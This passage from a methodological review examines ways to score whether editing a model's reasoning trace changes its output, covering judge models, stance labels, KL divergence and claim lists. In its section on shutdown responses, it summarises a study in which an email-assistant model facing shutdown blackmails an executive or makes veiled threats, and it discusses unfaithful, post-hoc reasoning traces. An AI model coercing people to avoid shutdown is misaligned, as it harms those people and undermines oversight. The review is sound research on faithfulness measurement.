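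φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

Khanzadeh also defines a yes-or-no violation, which occurs when S(a, a*) is above a threshold τ and the strength of the edit is above a threshold λ. This means the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed, but the answer stayed the same.

The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates and shows the smallest number of items that could produce each rate after rounding.

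| Domain | Mean similarity | Mean φ | Violation rate | Fewest items possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 0.062 | 92% | 12 (11 of 12) |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.970 | 0.030 | 96% | 23 (22 of 23) |
| Mathematical logic | 0.671 | 0.329 | 20% | 5 (1 of 5) |

In the paper's main example, the agent answers a question about global warming. The edit makes it start from a premise that denies human-caused climate change, but its final answer is almost the same as before, with S = 0.9698. Khanzadeh concludes that the trace is a justification written after the fact, which is one possible explanation. But Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identifies the contradiction in a later step and returns to its usual view, much as the models did in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. If that happened here, the written correction may have produced the answer, and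 the trace would then have affected it. The paper prints neither the answers nor the intermediate steps, so readers can't tell whether it did.

The violation rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives no values for τ or λ and doesn't explain how it measured the strength of an edit. The choice of τ could matter a great deal. If it were 0.9 and the answers were long passages with one reversed sentence, then with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, nearly all of these would count as violations, and with GPT-4o about one in six would, based on the scores Aksoy and colleagues collected. They did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Khanzadeh doesn't publish the judge's prompt. It is also unclear how a judge produced a four-decimal similarity score.

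The paper also does not report a rerun baseline, which is how much the answers diverge when the agent runs again with no edit. The agent writes new steps after the edited one, so its answers would vary somewhat anyway. The missing baseline matters most for mathematics, where an unknown part of the 0.329 could be ordinary variation. It matters less for science, where a φ of 0.030 means that the answers barely changed.

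The conflict between 500 queries and 30 audited traces also affects the table. The paper gives an overall violation rate of 0.767 (23 out of 30) for the 30 traces. The table can't come from those traces, because the rates for general knowledge and science alone need at least 35 items. If it comes from the 500 queries and the three domains are the same size, the overall rate should be about 69 percent. The abstract also gives a rate of up to 0.77 for factual and scientific questions, well below the 92 and 96 percent in the table.

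The exact figures in *Project Ariadne* are weak evidence, but the broad pattern may still be right. Lanham and colleagues, using a score that needed no judge, also found that answers depended on the trace far more in algebra than in school science.

### Formatting, style and filenames

The best-controlled evidence on how style affects judges comes from studies of quality judgments. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. Soumik measured bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.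 Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore chose the markdown version at least 76 percent of the time.

Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik and a second annotator judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for four of the model judges. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people, who agreed with each other on just 53 percent of the pairs. The models' bias was weakest for creative writing and generally stronger for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists are arguably useful.

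The effect of length varied more. Soumik paired short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to add no new facts. Llama 3.3 had a bias of 0.44 toward the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges respond to style, substance or both. They took 600 research ideas from published papers and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more confident. Others removed supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added information. Judges then scored each version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

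The paper's style measure reduces to the average absolute gap between the score of a restyled idea and the score of a simple paraphrase, because the plain version of the idea cancels out of the formula. For four general-purpose judges, this gap averaged 0.566 points. Some of it may be legitimate, since the largest effect was on clarity, which is partly a matter of style. Some may also be random variation, which doesn't cancel out when absolute differences are averaged.

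The results on substance are more worrying. The judges gave the stronger version of an idea a higher score only 50 percent of the time, and a strong idea in plain language beat a weak one in persuasive language 55 percent of the time. The judges often failed to reward better substance, but they weren't necessarily guessing, because both tests counted ties as losses.

Style appeared to have almost no effect on one specialized judge's scores when it also received background literature, with a gap of only 0.078. But the judge gave nearly everything the same score, so it never scored the stronger idea higher. In an intervention experiment, a judge that always answers "equivalent" would look just as robust if the researcher tested it only on rewordings.

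A document's filename can affect the score a judge gives it. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Each document appeared under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude", and each judge rated every pairing of document and filename 152 times. The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points. The largest gap between two filenames for the same document was 0.85 points, in Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings.

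The effects also changed direction from one document to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated one document 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, and another 0.56 points lower. Subtracting a label's average effect from every score therefore wouldn't correct the individual scores.

### From quality to equivalence

None of these three studies examined whether two texts make the same recommendations. A judge can prefer a bulleted memo and still correctly report that its advice is the same, so a markdown bias of 0.76 doesn't mean that a judge would count 76 percent of reformatted memos as changed. The high scores for reworded summaries in *SLS-Bench* suggest that false alarms could be rare when the prompt is about content. The quality studies are more useful for identifying features that could distort a judge's verdict when the question is vague or the case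 is close.

Missed changes may be the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims and checked whether the verdicts changed. They kept only the edits that a majority of three independent human labelers agreed had the intended effect. Changes of format, tone or word order, which should not affect the verdict, altered it only 3 to 8 percent of the time. But edits that made a claim go further than its evidence altered the verdict only 32 percent of the time on average.

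The judges were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that removed a hedge. Replacing a quantifier with a stronger one changed about 45 percent of verdicts, while removing a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves", changed only 21 percent.

These judges gave a verdict on each claim and did not compare two versions. A judge that sees both memos has an easier task and should catch more changes, but the result suggests it may still miss an edit that changes only how firm the advice is. Frias's encoder also did worst on this kind of change, so using a judge and an encoder together wouldn't necessarily catch it.

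### One set of traces, three faithfulness rates

A judge's verdict also depends on how the researcher defines the thing it is looking for. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, demonstrated this with 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open-weight models. In each case the prompt contained a hint toward a wrong answer, and the model switched to that answer. Young wanted to know how often the trace acknowledged the hint and used three classifiers to find out:

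- A set of 38 text patterns searched for explicit references to the hint. By this measure, 74.4 percent of the traces were faithful.
- A pipeline used the same patterns and then had three language models vote on the traces that no pattern had caught. Its rate was 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and not just come up in passing. Its rate was 69.7 percent.

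The gap was much larger for some hints. When the hint was the opinion of someone such as a professor, the pipeline classified 97.3 percent of traces as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 only 53.9 percent. They disagreed on 885 of these traces, and in 883 of them only the pipeline classified the trace as faithful. A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the problem, and reports reaching B as well. The pipeline classifies this trace as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 treats the analysis as independent and concludes that the trace doesn't give the hint as a reason.

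Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them. The stricter one seems closer to what most people want from a faithful trace. These models had all switched to the hinted answer, so a trace that presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence is probably misleading. But the stricter rate still depends on the definition used, and changing the definition can change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

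Young's classifiers each examined a single trace rather than comparing outputs, but the same problem arises when a judge decides whether two outputs are equivalent. Suppose an edit leads the model to drop the staffing reviews from the clinic memo and change nothing else. Under the *FactCorrector* prompt, a judge should call the memos different if it considers the reviews critical. Under the prompt in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, it should call them equivalent, because one contains part of the other's content. If many edits had this effect, two teams using different prompts could score the same memos and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model used its trace.

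Young recommends publishing the judge's full prompt and reporting the range of results from at least two classifiers. For an intervention experiment, that could mean reporting two shares of changed memos, one under a strict definition of equivalence and one under a lenient definition. If the two shares are close, the result depends little on the definition.

### Remedies

Swapping the order of the two texts is the most common safeguard, but the evidence on whether it is still necessary is mixed. Soumik showed judges pairs of identical answers and found a position bias of at most 0.04. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has judges compare answers containing advertisements, found that swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31 percent of the time on average, and 24 percent for the most stable of eight judges. These results can both be true, because a judge may have no general lean toward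 the first text and still change its verdict on close calls when the order changes.

Random variation doesn't fully explain these reversals. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which is about edited images, one judge reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5 percent when asked the same question again.

When swapping the order of two outputs reversed a judge's verdict, Soumik recorded a tie. On a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, this lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11 percentage points because it threw away correct verdicts. In an intervention experiment, the corresponding rule would record a reversal as "equivalent", which would lower the divergence score and make models appear to ignore their traces more than they do. Whether two outputs are equivalent doesn't depend on their order, so at least one of the two verdicts must be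 wrong. It would be better to report these pairs as unresolved and have a person read them.

Hiding which memo was written after the edit takes almost no effort. The researcher can call the memos A and B, assign the letters at random, and remove filenames and other metadata. The judge shouldn't see the edited trace either, since it could then infer what was supposed to change. Popov tested authors' names, not labels such as "original" and "edited", so the benefit of hiding those labels is unknown, but the filename results make it risky to assume that a label is harmless.

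Warning the judge about style is less promising. When Ji and colleagues prompted judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average style gap rose from 0.566 to 0.581. They also trained a separate model to flag stylistic features, which greatly improved the recognition of substance but reduced the style gap only to 0.501. In Soumik's tests, asking the judge to reason step by step lowered the markdown bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik also suggests putting both texts in the same format before judging. This is the better option for memos, because a short program can remove headings, bullets and bold text without changing the words.

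A researcher can also require the judge to quote the passages that differ. A program can then confirm that the quotations appear in the memos, and a person can decide whether the difference matters without rereading everything. For an omission, the judge would quote the requirement from one memo and state that the other has no counterpart. Requiring quotations should expose many false reports of a change, but not changes the judge missed, because a verdict of "equivalent" comes with no quotations to check. No study above tested this requirement directly.

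False reports of equivalence are also easy to mistake for good performance. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording text without changing its meaning, addresses part of this problem by reporting edit distance alongside the judge's verdict. If two texts are nearly identical on the surface, a verdict of "same meaning" is weak evidence that the judge can recognize a paraphrase or would notice a missing "not".

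Someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with people's, and a poor choice of examples can make the comparison almost worthless. In *Brittlebench* (2026), people and a judge agreed 94 percent of the time on whether an edit to a question had preserved the information needed to answer it. But the judge found only 5 failures in 2,400 edits, so a judge that approved every edit would have agreed with people about as often. A useful sample needs many memos whose advice changed, including some where only one requirement or the firmness of a recommendation changed.

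The sample should also consist of full memos. In *PTEB* (2025), the rank correlation between judges' similarity ratings and people's was at least 0.80 for sentences of fewer than 10 words, but about 0.64 for sentences of 20 words or more. Smaller judges need a separate check because their errors may be mostly of one kind. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that its small judge differed from a much larger one by only 1.4 percent on average, but mostly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unusually. In an intervention experiment, a judge with that bias would count paraphrases as changes and make the trace look more influential than it was.

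People don't always agree with one another either. Chen and colleagues' three annotators agreed almost perfectly that reformatting a claim doesn't change its meaning. But when an edit made part of a claim more precise, one annotator usually thought the claim had changed and the other two almost never did. No judge could match all three, so the researcher has to decide how to treat such cases before scoring starts.

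## Reducing an output to its decision or stance

With extraction, the researcher decides what counts as a change before comparing any outputs. For the clinic memo, the researcher might care only whether the memo recommends keeping the clinic open. A person or a program reads each memo separately and records "keep" or "close". D is then 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they differ, as for a multiple-choice question.

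### The case for it

Wording, length and order don't affect D unless they affect the label. A reversed recommendation counts in full whether the memo has three sentences or forty, so D avoids the dilution that affects embedding distance and similarity ratings. Averages are also easy to interpret again, since a mean D of 0.3 means the recommendation changed in 30 percent of the memos.

Labeling each memo separately also removes the need to swap the order of the memos. People can check a label, such as whether a memo recommends keeping a clinic open, much faster than they can compare two memos line by line.

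The main drawback is that the researcher has to guess correctly what the edit might change. A keep/close label misses a change in how the city will pay for the clinic, while embedding distance changes at least slightly with almost any change in the text. Extraction therefore suits experiments about a particular decision better than a search for any effect an edit might have.

### Building a label

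Every output must fit exactly one category. Some memos will list arguments on both sides and recommend nothing, so a labeler who could choose only "keep" or "close" would have to guess. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark built around reasoning edits, includes "I don't know" in every set of labels to cover outputs that waver or reach no conclusion.

The simplest way to extract a label is to search for set phrases, but this can give different labels to answers that differ only in wording. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two ways of detecting refusals of harmful requests. A list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught only 36 percent of the refusals that people had identified, while a classifier model caught 84 percent. If an edit led a model to stop apologizing but still refuse, the phrase list would label many of its refusals as compliance.

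Classifiers and language models also make mistakes, so researchers need to compare their labels with people's. Han and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to extract stances and had eight graduate students check it on a sample of 1,035 decisions. Its micro-F1 was 0.952, which here equals the share of labels that matched. After a correction for chance agreement, the students agreed with o3 as closely as they agreed with one another.

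Even this level of accuracy leaves a fair amount of noise in D, because D depends on two labels. Suppose a two-way label is right 95.2 percent of the time and its errors are independent. Exactly one of the two labels would then be wrong in 2 × 0.952 × 0.048, or about 9 percent, of pairs, so that share of unchanged decisions would seem to have changed. The figure would be lower if the extractor tended to make the same mistake on both outputs, which is plausible when they are similar.

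Overall accuracy can also hide errors that all go in one direction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three classifiers with three human annotators on 50 responses, and the panel matched the human majority on 45. It matched all 39 responses on which the annotators agreed, but only 6 of the 11 on which they split. In all five mismatches, the panel recorded a refusal and most of the annotators did not. If an edit mainly made borderline responses more common, this panel would probably exaggerate the rise in refusals.

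After labeling the outputs, the researcher can compare them individually or compare their distributions. Suppose a model recommends keeping the clinic in 70 of 100 memos before an edit and in 70 of 100 after it. The distributions are identical, so there is no sign that the edit affected the decision. But if the researcher pairs the memos at random, about 42 percent of the pairs will disagree (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing distributions avoids mistaking this random disagreement for an effect of the edit, but it requires many outputs for each prompt.

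### Four designs

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut reasoning traces short and record whether the model refuses the request. The table compares their design with three others.

| Study | Label for each output | Number of outputs | What the researchers compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao and colleagues | Whether a list includes one expected item | 100 per question, model and condition | Share of lists that include the item |
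| Han and colleagues | A stance from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a paper review | One with the edit and one without | Whether the stance changed |
| *Thought Branches* | One of six responses to a planned shutdown | 100 per sentence of the trace | Distributions of labels with and without the sentence |
| Ri and colleagues | Refusal or compliance | 8 for each of 8 traces at each cutoff | How often responses from the same partial trace disagree |

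### One item in a list

Hao and colleagues chose questions for which their label would be nearly constant without an edit. They sampled 50 lists per candidate question from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the question only if one item appeared in at least 80 percent of them. Because the baseline is so stable, a large drop in how often that item appears is almost certainly due to the inserted thought. They also tried a more plausible reason for leaving out Einstein than the hostile one, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

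| Model | Item present, no edit | Item present, hostile reason | Item present, plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The drops varied a lot by question. For DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation across questions was over 30 percentage points. (An appendix puts three of the 50 questions below 90 percent without an edit for two of the models, while the main results give minimums of 95 and 96 percent, so the exact baseline is uncertain.)

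The label depends partly on the answer's format. In a smaller test, the item stayed in 12 percent of five-item lists and 27 percent of eight-item lists despite the hostile reason. A longer list has more room for the item, although the questions may also have differed between the two lengths. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 leaves Einstein out of its top five and then names him under "Honorable Mentions". Hao and colleagues describe this list as excluding Einstein, but a program that searched the whole answer for his name would count him as present.

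The label ignores the rest of the list, so D would be 0 if an edit led the model to replace the other four scientists and keep Einstein, and 1 if the model replaced only Einstein.

### A stance in the reasoning and the answer

Han and colleagues' benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including law, mathematics and paper review. For each problem, o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers tested 12 open-weight models by placing this argument, r′, at the start of each model's trace and letting the model continue. They then extracted the stance of the new reasoning and of the new answer.

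They score a pair of outputs only if r′ argues for a different stance from the one in the model's original reasoning. This is their contrast condition:

S(r′) ≠ S(r)

where S(·) is the stance extracted from a text. Without it, a result of "no change" would be ambiguous. If the model had already wanted to reject a paper and r′ also argued for rejection, an unchanged verdict would reveal nothing about whether the model used its trace.

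The condition is sensible, but it excludes more than half of the data, since only 47 percent of paper-review pairs met it on average. Because r′ always supports the wrong verdict, the model had originally judged most of the remaining papers correctly. The results may not apply to papers that the model had misjudged.

The next step matters more for anyone who wants to use the benchmark to measure changes in outputs. Han and colleagues count an edit as having causal influence if

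S(r_new) ≠ S(r) or S(y′) ≠ S(y)

where r_new is the reasoning that the model writes after r′, and y and y′ are the original and new answers. An edit can therefore pass the test by changing the stance of the reasoning while the answer keeps its original stance. This accounted for 52 percent of the passes for gpt-oss-120b and 49 percent for gpt-oss-20b. For Magistral-Small it was 35 percent, and for the other nine models it was between 2 and 20 percent.

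Counting changes in the reasoning suits Han and colleagues' purpose, because they also check whether the reasoning and the answer agree. In their main result, 49.7 percent of outputs were unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies, such as an answer that departs from the reasoning before it without explaining why, so the figure is not the share of answers that stayed the same. A researcher who wants D for the output should use only the second half of the test, S(y′) ≠ S(y).

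Even then, a paper review has only two main stances, "positive" and "negative". Suppose a model first rejects a paper because it has no control group, and after the edit rejects it because the sample is too small. The change is substantive because the new review makes different assertions, but D is still 0 because both reviews are negative. A binary stance can also exaggerate a small change, since a review that moves from barely positive to barely negative gets the same D as one that moves from enthusiastic praise to outright rejection.

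### Six responses to a shutdown

*Thought Branches* uses more categories. In its main scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Another model sorts the assistant's emails into six categories: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail.

To test a sentence of the trace, the researchers generate 100 continuations from that point and select those in which a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. They then compare the distribution of labels for these outputs with the distribution when the original sentence is present. Their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(k) is the share of outputs in category k without the original sentence and Q(k) is the share with it, then

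D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k) / Q(k))

where the sum runs over all the categories. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

For sentences about self-preservation, the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even among continuations in which the idea never returned. With two equally common categories, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 54–46. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. *Thought Branches* presents this as suggestive, not definitive, evidence that statements about self-preservation do little to cause the blackmail.

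KL divergence treats all categories as equally different from one another, as this invented example shows:

| Distribution | Explicit blackmail | Veiled threats | Acceptance | KL divergence from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After edit A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.115 |
| After edit B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.115 |

Edit A makes some of the threats less direct, while edit B replaces the same number of threats with acceptance. Most people would consider edit B much more important, but both get the same score. Reporting only the divergence hides this difference, so it is better to also report the share of outputs in each category.

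Another problem is that the divergence is infinite if the edit produces a category that was empty in the original distribution. For example, if the model blackmails someone only after the edit, Q(k) is 0 for blackmail. Researchers can avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, but the size of that amount then affects the score. Adding up the absolute differences in shares and dividing by two avoids the problem. For edits A and B this gives 0.2, which means that at least a fifth of the outputs would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

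### Refusal by vote

Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight models. Their prompts included harmful requests and harmless requests that might look harmful. Four classifiers labeled each final response. When the researchers needed a yes-or-no label, they counted a response as a refusal only if at least three classifiers labeled it one, so a 2–2 tie counted as compliance.

For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one off at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length. They then generated eight responses from each partial trace. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, their score is the average of

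4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight responses have the same label and 1 when they are evenly split. Responses that refused or complied at random, like coin flips, would average 0.875. The actual scores were below 0.2 for every model, even after only 20 percent of the trace.

This shows that the decision rarely varied after the first fifth of the trace, but the first fifth might still have determined it. Comparing responses with and without a trace is more informative. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt in each condition and took the majority label, which was the same in both conditions for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Their simple classifier could also predict the final label fairly well from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95.

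Together, these results are good evidence that the traces had limited influence on whether the models refused, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the response. A model that complies with a harmful request might give a vague outline without a trace and precise instructions with one, and both would count as compliance. Majority labels can also hide changes in how often a model refuses, since the label stays the same if refusals fall from 31 out of 32 to 17.

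### Hedged and indirect wording

Extraction discards most differences in style, but style can still matter when an output is close to the boundary between two categories. *Thought Branches* separates veiled threats from explicit blackmail by asking whether the model clearly states that it will expose the secret if the executive goes ahead. It gives "It would be a shame if your secrets got out" as an example of a veiled threat. An edit that only made the model's wording more indirect could therefore move many responses into another category, even though the demand and the secret stayed the same.

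Some people would call a shift between a hint and an open threat a substantive change, because the two are different acts. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model still tries to coerce the executive should combine the two categories before comparing outputs. An email that combines a business argument with a hint about the affair could also be hard to classify, because the classification prompt asks for the dominant strategy but allows several categories to apply at once. The paper reports no human check of these labels.

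Studies of refusals give a better idea of how often such cases are hard to label. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for partial refusals, which are easy to confuse with compliance plus a disclaimer. Its human annotators agreed on only 49 percent of these cases, and its automatic labels caught only 42 percent of them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined WildGuard, one of the four classifiers that Ri and colleagues used. WildGuard labeled as refusals some responses that asked for clarification or offered partial help, though human annotators were divided on them. An edit that led a model to ask more clarifying questions could therefore raise its measured refusal rate even if the model never declined a request.

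Written rules can make labels depend less on tone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) both count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, so an apology at the start doesn't change the label. Both also count a response as a refusal if it stays on topic but gives nothing that would help with the harmful request. Someone still has to decide how much detail counts as help, but that decision depends on content rather than tone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* uses a third label, "ambiguous", for responses that only ask for clarification.

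Another solution is to record directness separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) first labels whether a response fails to comply, then whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. Its judge matched the human labels on 95 of 100 responses for the first label and 76 of 77 for the second. An edit that only made refusals less direct would change only the second label. The same approach would work for memos, with one label for the recommendation and another for how firm it is.

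### Keep or close

Unlike lexical overlap, a keep/close label handles all four variants of the clinic memo correctly. D is 0 for both versions that keep the original decisions and 1 for both that reverse them, however much of the wording they share with the original. The label does much worse on changes that leave the clinic open:

| Change to the original memo (all invented) | New label | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
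| A new property tax pays for the clinic instead of reserves | Keep | 0 |
| The clinic stays open through 2026 instead of 2028 | Keep | 0 |
| The memo no longer requires staffing reviews | Keep | 0 |
| "Should keep" becomes "could consider keeping" | Keep or unclear | 0 or 1 |
| The clinic stays open only if the state pays half the cost | Keep or unclear | 0 or 1 |

The first three changes are clearly substantive, but the label doesn't reflect any of them. A council member who opposes new taxes might switch sides after reading the first version. Whether D detects the last two depends on the rules for borderline cases. If tentative support counts as "keep", D doesn't change when the recommendation weakens. If it counts as "unclear", a small change in tone could affect D as much as closing the clinic.

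Adding labels solves part of the problem. The researcher could record the source of funding, the closing date, whether the memo requires staffing reviews, and how firm the main recommendation is. D could then be the share of labels that changed, but reporting each label separately would be more useful, because a new closing date and a new source of funding may not matter equally. The researcher would also need to check the model's answers for each label against human judgments, since a model that reliably identifies the decision may be much worse at judging firmness.

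Reading a pilot sample of edited and unedited memos helps the researcher choose the labels, as long as they fix the labels before scoring the rest of the memos. But an edit could have an effect that never appeared in the pilot, such as a new recommendation to close the clinic's pharmacy. To catch that, the researcher would have to extract every claim in each memo instead of answers to a fixed set of questions.

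## Reducing an essay or plan to a list of claims

Instead of assigning fixed labels, a researcher can list all the atomic claims in each memo and compare the two lists. A list keeps far more of the memo than a single label does, but discards most of its wording, order and format. Comparing the lists also shows where the memos differ. If only the new list has a claim about closing the clinic's pharmacy, the researcher can read that claim and decide whether it matters.

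Claim lists may also help the people who check the scores. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 160 crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. For half of the comparisons, the interface also listed each answer's claims and linked similar ones. Participants' choices matched the dataset's labels 66.3 percent of the time with the lists and 61.6 percent without them, and the lists added about 18 seconds per comparison. The gain is modest, and choosing the more helpful answer is a different task from spotting a change. Shi and colleagues warn that the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, but this doesn't matter when the aim is to ignore style.

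### From two texts to four counts

The method comes from fact-checking. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) traces part of it to 2003, when Voorhees proposed grading answers by the small pieces of useful information, or "nuggets", they contain. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a model's text into atomic facts and scores it by the share that a trusted source supports. Many later tools use the same approach.

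In an intervention experiment, the other memo takes the place of the trusted source. The comparison has four steps:

1. Split each memo into atomic claims. "The council should fund the clinic and review its staffing" becomes two claims.
2. Restore missing context, so that each claim makes sense alone. "It should do so from reserves" becomes "The council should fund the clinic from reserves."
3. Match claims across the two lists, either by similarity or by entailment, which means checking whether one claim follows from the other.
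4. Count the claims that the memos share and those that the new memo omits, adds or contradicts.

The simplest divergence score treats the two lists as sets. If S is the number of shared claims, M the number that appear only in the original and A the number that appear only in the new memo, then

D = 1 − S / (S + M + A)

This is the Jaccard distance again, with claims in place of words. A reversed claim adds one to M and one to A, because the original claim is gone and its opposite is new.

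Prompts borrowed from fact-checking need care when used to split a text into claims. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only claims that a source could verify, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) adopts its procedure. A source can't verify that a council should keep a clinic open, so this kind of extractor might discard the memo's recommendations and keep the background.

Restoring context before splitting seems to help. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared several setups on 635 sentences with human-written atomic facts. The best setup rewrote the text to restore context, then split it one sentence at a time. Its F1, which combines precision (how much of the extracted material is right) with recall (how much of the right material was extracted), was 81.8 out of 100. This F1 is based on shared words, so harmless rewording can lower it.

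It is easy to lose conditions when splitting an essay or plan into claims. "The clinic should stay open only if the state pays half the cost" is a single claim. An extractor that reduces it to "The clinic should stay open" changes the advice before any answers are compared.

### How finely to split

Researchers give their models very different instructions for splitting text into claims. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts its model to write a separate statement for each piece of information in a paragraph. *CWF* (2026), a framework for popular science writing, prompts its model to split a statement only when necessary and to produce no more than three claims.

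How finely the prompt splits a text into claims can change D considerably. The original clinic memo has three sentences, which a coarse prompt might leave as three claims. A finer prompt might produce six: keep the clinic open, do so through 2028, fund it, use reserves, require staffing reviews, and hold them quarterly. If the new memo only changes 2028 to 2026, D is 0.50 with three claims and 0.29 with six.

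Inconsistent splitting is worse. If a model splits one copy of the memo into three claims and an identical copy into six, one-to-one matching can pair at most three of the six, so D is at least 0.50 even though nothing changed. The same prompt could produce a milder version of this effect when one memo uses long compound sentences and the other uses short ones, making a change in style look like a change in substance.

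It is less clear how large the problem is in practice. *FactEHR* (2024) had several models split the same clinical notes and found that the number of facts varied by model, with OpenAI's o1-mini producing the most per sentence. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that how a system splits claims affects its fact-checking results, and that splitting doesn't reliably improve them.

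Other evidence is more reassuring. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting those splits changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged across all 120. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared the claims that two models extracted from the same texts and found their wording quite similar. But that test matched each of the first model's claims to the closest claim from the second, so claims that only the second model extracted would barely affect the result.

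These findings are compatible. A factuality score averages over the claims in one text, so splitting a true claim into two true claims hardly changes it. An overlap score also requires two texts to be split consistently with each other, so small inconsistencies could affect it more. A low error rate in fact-checking therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in measuring overlap.

A researcher can avoid part of the problem by splitting one memo at a time into claims and looking for each claim in the full text of the other. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, which tells the model to answer "yes" if a response conveys the claim in any wording, and "no" if it omits, contradicts or only partly covers the claim. Running the check in both directions would find missing and added claims. But a yes-or-no answer isn't enough for memos, because dropping the staffing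 reviews and forbidding them would both count as "no". The prompt would need a separate answer for contradiction.

### Finding each claim's counterpart

Matching claims between answers is probably the hardest step. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes measuring how consistently a model makes each claim across repeated answers to the same question. Its experiments cover only short answers, and it lists as an open problem how to align claims across longer answers that paraphrase or reorder their content. Editing a trace often leads to answers like these.

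*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tests how well 14 open-weight models can compare two texts and extract the passages that agree, the passages that conflict and the passages unique to one text. The benchmark has about 22,000 pairs of texts, including peer reviews of the same paper and news articles about the same event. The table gives F1 scores for the strongest model, Gemma-4-31B, on three versions of the task.

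| Task | Agreeing passages | Conflicting passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify a pair that the researchers supply | 90 | 87 |
| Pair up relevant passages that the researchers supply | 68 | 75 |
| Find and pair the passages in the full texts | 61 | 49 |

The model usually recognized a conflict when it saw the two passages side by side, but it often failed to find the passages itself. It did better on unique passages, with an F1 of about 76. In a sample of 300 errors, 15 percent were passages the model called unique although the other text had related information. This kind of error counts one reworded claim as a missing claim and an added claim, which raises D even though only the style changed.

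These scores probably understate what a researcher could achieve today. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, and Hossain and Karmaker turned off the models' reasoning modes. In another 23 percent of the sampled errors, the model found relevant content but copied the wrong span or changed its wording, which often wouldn't matter for counting claims. Language models also produced the reference answers, though human annotators agreed with at least 83 percent of them in each category.

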